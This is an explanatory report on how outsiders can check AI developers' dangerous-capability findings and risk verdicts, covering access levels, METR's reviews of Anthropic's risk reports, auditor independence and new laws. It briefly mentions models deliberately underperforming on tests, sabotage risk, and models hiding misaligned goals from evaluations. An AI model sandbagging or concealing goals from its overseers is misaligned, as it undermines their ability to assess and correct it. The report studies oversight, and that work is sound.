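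### Repeating the tests

The easiest way to check a finding is to re-mark the answers, which doesn't require the model. Suppose the developer gives a biologist all 200 of Model A's answers, and she marks 50 of them, chosen at random, and agrees with every original mark. She can then be 95% confident that she would dispute at most 10 of the 200. Even if all 10 mistakes favoured the model, it would still have 112 correct answers, or 56%, against the experts' 22%.

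She can't tell from the answers whether the developer tested the right version, or whether a better setup would have raised the score. An outside tester has to run the model to find out. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) distinguish access to the model, information about it and time to test it, and propose three levels of external access.

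| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Query it without its safety training or filters, and read its reasoning | Safeguards, risky topics in the training data, the developer's statements about its own tests | At least 20 business days |
| AL2 | Also fine-tune it and see the probability it gives each token | Also how the developer ran its tests | At least 20 business days |
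| AL3 | Also inspect and alter its internal workings | Also full test reports and transcripts, and what the training data contained | More than 20 business days |

Deeper access matters most when a model scores badly. If Model A had given only 8 correct answers, a tester with AL2 access could fine-tune it to see whether the skill was hidden. With AL3 access, the tester could also look inside the model for signs that it was deliberately underperforming. Model A's actual score of 122 is hard to explain without skill unless the answers were in its training data, so the tester would mainly want to know what that data contained.

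The biologist's request doesn't fit the access levels well, because transcripts of the developer's own tests belong to AL3. But Charnock and colleagues note that a developer doesn't have to offer the same level in every respect, so it could share the transcripts without giving equally deep access to the model.

Some recent tests gave outside testers less time than even AL1 provides. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, they had a week or less. The 20-business-day figure comes from the EU's Code of Practice, which describes it as appropriate for most evaluations. Charnock and colleagues also match their levels to the Code's standards for "appropriate" access, though they acknowledge the Code is open to interpretation. They think developers could offer AL2 today.

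Outside testers also need some independence from the developer. The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluators, has a standard for this called AEF-1, which sets minimum conditions for an outside evaluation. SecureBio, which helped write it, explains how it meets each part:

| Part of AEF-1 | What SecureBio does |
|---|---|
| Access and resources | Asks for versions without filters or safety training, and says in its report if its access was insufficient |
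| Conflicts of interest | Sometimes accepts payment for its costs, never payment that depends on the results, and discloses which |
| Analytic autonomy | Chooses the methods and controls the analysis and the text |
| Transparent methods and results | Names the tests, settings, model versions and period of access |
| Sensitive information | Lets developers point out confidential business information but not remove bad results, and says whether redactions affect its conclusions |

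SecureBio also keeps some questions private and compares models' scores on those with their scores on the questions it shares, which can show whether a model has already seen the shared ones. It publishes its own report where it can, as it did for GPT-5.5, so that nobody takes its findings out of context.

These practices mostly protect the finding. An evaluator could follow all of them without asking whether the developer's "High" follows from the scores.

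### A review of an argument

METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, published in May 2026, checks a verdict from Anthropic's February report. Anthropic had concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker Anthropic models posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research.

Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 could not easily do the job of an entry-level researcher at the company. Because Anthropic treated AI research as an early indicator for other fields, it took this as a sign that the model was not close to automating research in any field. The model had saturated most of the relevant tests, so the evidence came mainly from a survey of 16 employees.

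METR rated the reasoning behind each claim separately from its own agreement with the claim. The labels in the second column below are not METR's.

| Anthropic's claim | Kind of statement | METR on the reasoning | METR's own view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 is not at, or very close to, the point of fully automating research in key fields | Capability finding | Significant issues | Agrees |
| This is enough to consider the risk low for now | Bridging premise | Significant issues | Uncertain |
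| The risk of a catastrophe is very low | Risk estimate | Significant issues | Agrees |

The survey's most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". An employee who put the chance at 1% and one who put it at 45% would have given the same answer, so even 16 such answers could not show that the chance was very low. METR suggested adding an option such as "<1%" or letting people enter any percentage.

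Five of the 16 had at first given a different answer. Anthropic contacted them and reported that the five had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic on reflection. METR had no reason to think Anthropic had pressed them hard, though it saw only summaries of the conversations. It objected that Anthropic had followed up only with people whose answers implied more risk, which could bias the result. The wording could also bias it, since the key question appeared in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see".

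METR also doubted that employees can judge such things accurately. In its own 2025 trial, experienced programmers believed AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower. Those programmers overrated AI, so the trial gives reason to distrust such surveys, but it isn't evidence that Anthropic's staff underrated Opus 4.6.

The argument had other problems that a better survey would not have fixed. METR pointed out that AI could speed up progress enormously without automating research completely, for example if it did all the engineering and experiments while people chose the direction, so the danger could be real even if the finding was true. Anthropic also gave no explicit argument that AI research would be automated before other dangerous fields. METR thought the claim was probably right but wanted evidence for it.

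METR wrote that, based on Anthropic's evidence alone, it would probably have disagreed that the risk was very low. It agreed because of its own tests of Opus 4.6, and because the model had been in public use for months without credible reports that it had automated any dangerous field of research. Anthropic could not have had those months of evidence when it released the model. METR's agreement therefore supports Anthropic's estimate, but not the way Anthropic reached it.

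### What the updated review changed

METR wrote two versions of the review. The original covers Anthropic's report as it stood on 27 April 2026, and the updated one allows for corrections that METR expected Anthropic to make.

In the original version, METR objected to Anthropic's statement that none of the participants believed Opus 4.6 met the threshold. One of the five people Anthropic contacted had never directly answered the question, so Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". An accurate summary would have been that 15 people put the chance below 50% after the follow-up and one did not answer. METR dropped this objection from the updated version, along with a minor one that Anthropic had left out the word "modest" when describing the software improvements.

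Both corrections concern how Anthropic reported the survey. The objections to the argument remained, and METR reached the same conclusion in both versions. Similarly, if Model A's developer found a marking error and changed 122 to 121, a reader who doubted P1 or P2 would have no reason to stop. METR recommends the original version, which is sensible because it records what Anthropic first published.

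### Earlier and later reviews

METR had been more satisfied with Anthropic's case on sabotage, the risk that a model acts on its own in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) concluded that the evidence, taken together, was strong enough to support the verdict that the risk from Claude Opus 4 was very low. An earlier draft had listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues. The published review listed 9 minor and 3 significant ones, partly because Anthropic had improved its report in the meantime. METR began its official review of the automated research section only after Anthropic had published that section.

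In its March 2026 *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report*, METR again agreed with Anthropic, this time that the risk from Opus 4.6 was "very low but not negligible". But METR found several of the supporting claims weak, and was uncertain about one of them, that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from Anthropic's tests. METR wrote that it would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without major incidents.

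METR agreed with Anthropic's estimates in all three of these reviews, but it relied more and more on evidence from outside the company's reports. Evidence from public use arrives only after a release, so a reviewer can't use it to check the verdict that the release depends on.

METR has reviewed two sections of the August 2026 report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal version for their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, and they describe the review as relatively lightweight. In November, METR reviewed the section on automated research with far more access, and thought Anthropic's July models might already have crossed the early warning threshold.

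The greater access did not give the public much more to check. On the same day, METR published a broader study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could share its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers move faster. METR listed what it could and could not discuss, and warned that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Another reviewer with the same access might therefore have reached different conclusions.

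### Anthropic's rules for outside review

Anthropic decides whether a model has crossed its threshold for automated AI research, and its rules require an outside review of a heavily redacted Risk Report only if it decides the model has. METR and Anthropic disagreed about whether the July models had crossed the threshold, so Anthropic's disputed verdict also determined whether an outside review was required.

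Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, can request a review in other cases. According to The Next Web, the trust had not done so when the August report came out. Anthropic also arranges outside reviews when its rules don't require them, as it did with METR.

When a review is required, the reviewers must know how tests for dangerous capabilities can mislead. They can't have a financial interest in Anthropic or family, romantic or household ties with its staff. The Trust approves the choice of reviewers. Anthropic may redact the copy it gives reviewers only for legal reasons, and the reviewers may publish anything that isn't confidential. They must assess the reasoning as well as the information, and say whether any redaction matters to their disagreements.

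Anthropic asks for their comments within 30 days. METR took 52 days, from 6 March to 27 April, to produce the two versions of its review of a single section.

About once a year, Anthropic also has a third party check whether it followed the main procedures in its policy. This check covers "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". The reviewer could confirm that Anthropic published its Risk Reports on time without looking at a test score or an argument.

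### Dangerous and confidential details

Developers can't publish everything a checker would want. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* on biological tests suggests three tiers of disclosure. Developers would publish an outline of the methods, the participants' backgrounds, the main results and the limitations. They would share full threat models and detailed interpretations of the results only with trusted experts and agencies. They would share specific vulnerabilities only with the few organisations that have to deal with them.

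For Model A, the public would get most of F1 to F3. Much of the reasoning behind P1, P2 and P4 would go to the trusted experts, and the evidence for P5 would go to an even smaller group. Most readers could then partly check the finding but would have to rely on others to check the verdict.

When a model has crossed a threshold, the brief also allows researchers to keep most of the harmful details private and publish only general information, such as the overall risk level. Readers would then see a rating such as "High" but not the finding behind it. The Forum reports that some experts want more openness when a developer claims that a model lacks a capability. There is less to hide if the claim is true, and people may skip precautions they need if it is false.

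One answer to secrecy is attestation, in which a trusted outsider reads the full version and publicly vouches for it. In 2025, METR confirmed that Anthropic had marked every redaction in its sabotage report, agreed with the reasons for them, and named the few that mattered to METR's own assessment. The same method would suit P5. A reviewer could confirm, without giving the figure or describing the attacks, that fewer than 10% of attackers get past the filters.

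A reviewer's attestation is less convincing when the evidence is ambiguous, as it was in METR's November study. In such cases, a second reviewer with the same access would help more than a longer statement from the first.

### Payment, access and deadlines

Developers decide who gets access and can usually end it. SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not one, because it has too few staff, is too close to Anthropic, and has no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. The essay quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works in a building with some of them. An accountant with similar ties might have to withdraw from an audit.

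METR published its view that Anthropic's evidence was inadequate even though Anthropic could have vetoed the review, which is some evidence of candour. But Anthropic had let METR say publicly that a review was under way, so a veto would have been conspicuous. METR also agreed with Anthropic about the overall level of risk.

Personal ties probably matter more for verdicts than for findings. Two biologists who re-mark Model A's answers with the same marking scheme should get similar totals, whatever they think of the developer. Goodwill toward the developer could much more easily influence a judgment that a risk is "very low".

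Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR would get access similar to an employee's. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, and wants its evaluators to hold no equity in the company. It no longer had a general veto over METR's November publications, but it could still redact non-public information, and METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so. These are real improvements, though Anthropic still chooses the evaluators and grants them access.

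Short deadlines are partly a commercial choice, but long tests have drawbacks. They can delay a release, and the developer may change the model so much in 20 business days that the results no longer apply to the version it sells. Charnock and colleagues suggest that deeper access can partly make up for a short deadline. For example, a tester who can see the probability of each token needs fewer runs to get a precise score.

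The developer could send P3, P4 and P6 to the verdict's reviewers while it is still training Model A, because those premises don't depend on the model's score. Only the premises that depend on the new tests would have to wait.

### Laws and the White House accord

As of December 2026, no American state requires an outside audit of either the capability findings or the harm verdict. California's SB 53, in force since January, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks. With each new frontier model, they must also publish a report summarising their assessment of catastrophic risks and the role of outside evaluators. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026), it will require developers with over $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours.

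Illinois goes further with SB 315, the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). The audits don't start until 2028. If the auditors mainly check whether a developer followed its own framework, they would confirm that Model A scored at least 12 and that the developer treated it as High. They would not have to regrade the answers or ask whether 12 was a sensible cut-off.

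The only national arrangement is a voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed in September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that it covers internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (Open Magazine) adds that the White House is considering whether to make it binding.

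Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the companies have agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December. The control standards are not due until January, so the companies may hire auditors before anyone has settled what the auditors should check.

People who run or work for audit firms have noticed the gap. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the AI auditors, and Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) argues that a credible market would keep careless firms from undercutting careful ones. Their firms might profit from rules for auditors, but their worry is reasonable because, without a common standard, a developer that can choose any auditor can choose an undemanding one.

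| Check | Status in December 2026 | Would it reach the finding? | Would it reach the verdict? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California and New York reports | California in force; New York from January 2027 | Only if outsiders follow up | Only if outsiders follow up |
| Illinois audit | From 2028 | Not if it covers only compliance | Whether the developer applied its own rule |
| Accord auditors | Voluntary; hiring due by 31 December | Depends on the standards and contracts | Depends on the standards and contracts |
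| Evaluation under AEF-1 | Voluntary | Yes | Only if the evaluator takes it on |
| Anthropic's external review | Required in limited cases | Through the evidence, without necessarily rerunning tests | Yes |
| Anthropic's annual procedural review | In its policy | No | No |

An audit of internal controls could still catch errors that matter to a verdict. An auditor who tested whether Anthropic's biological filters were running everywhere might have found the gap on its contractor platforms before April 2026. The February risk rating would then have been based on a better premise, even if the auditor had never read the rating.

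None of these checks settles how much risk is acceptable. METR assessed whether the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, but not whether the model's benefits justified that risk. Under Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy make that decision. The board and the Trust must approve it only when the company relies heavily on the argument that other developers' models would pose much of the risk anyway. For Model A, a reviewer can test the upper estimate of 0.08 attacks a year, but the limit of 0.01 is a choice that the chief executive has to defend to the board, to governments and to the public.
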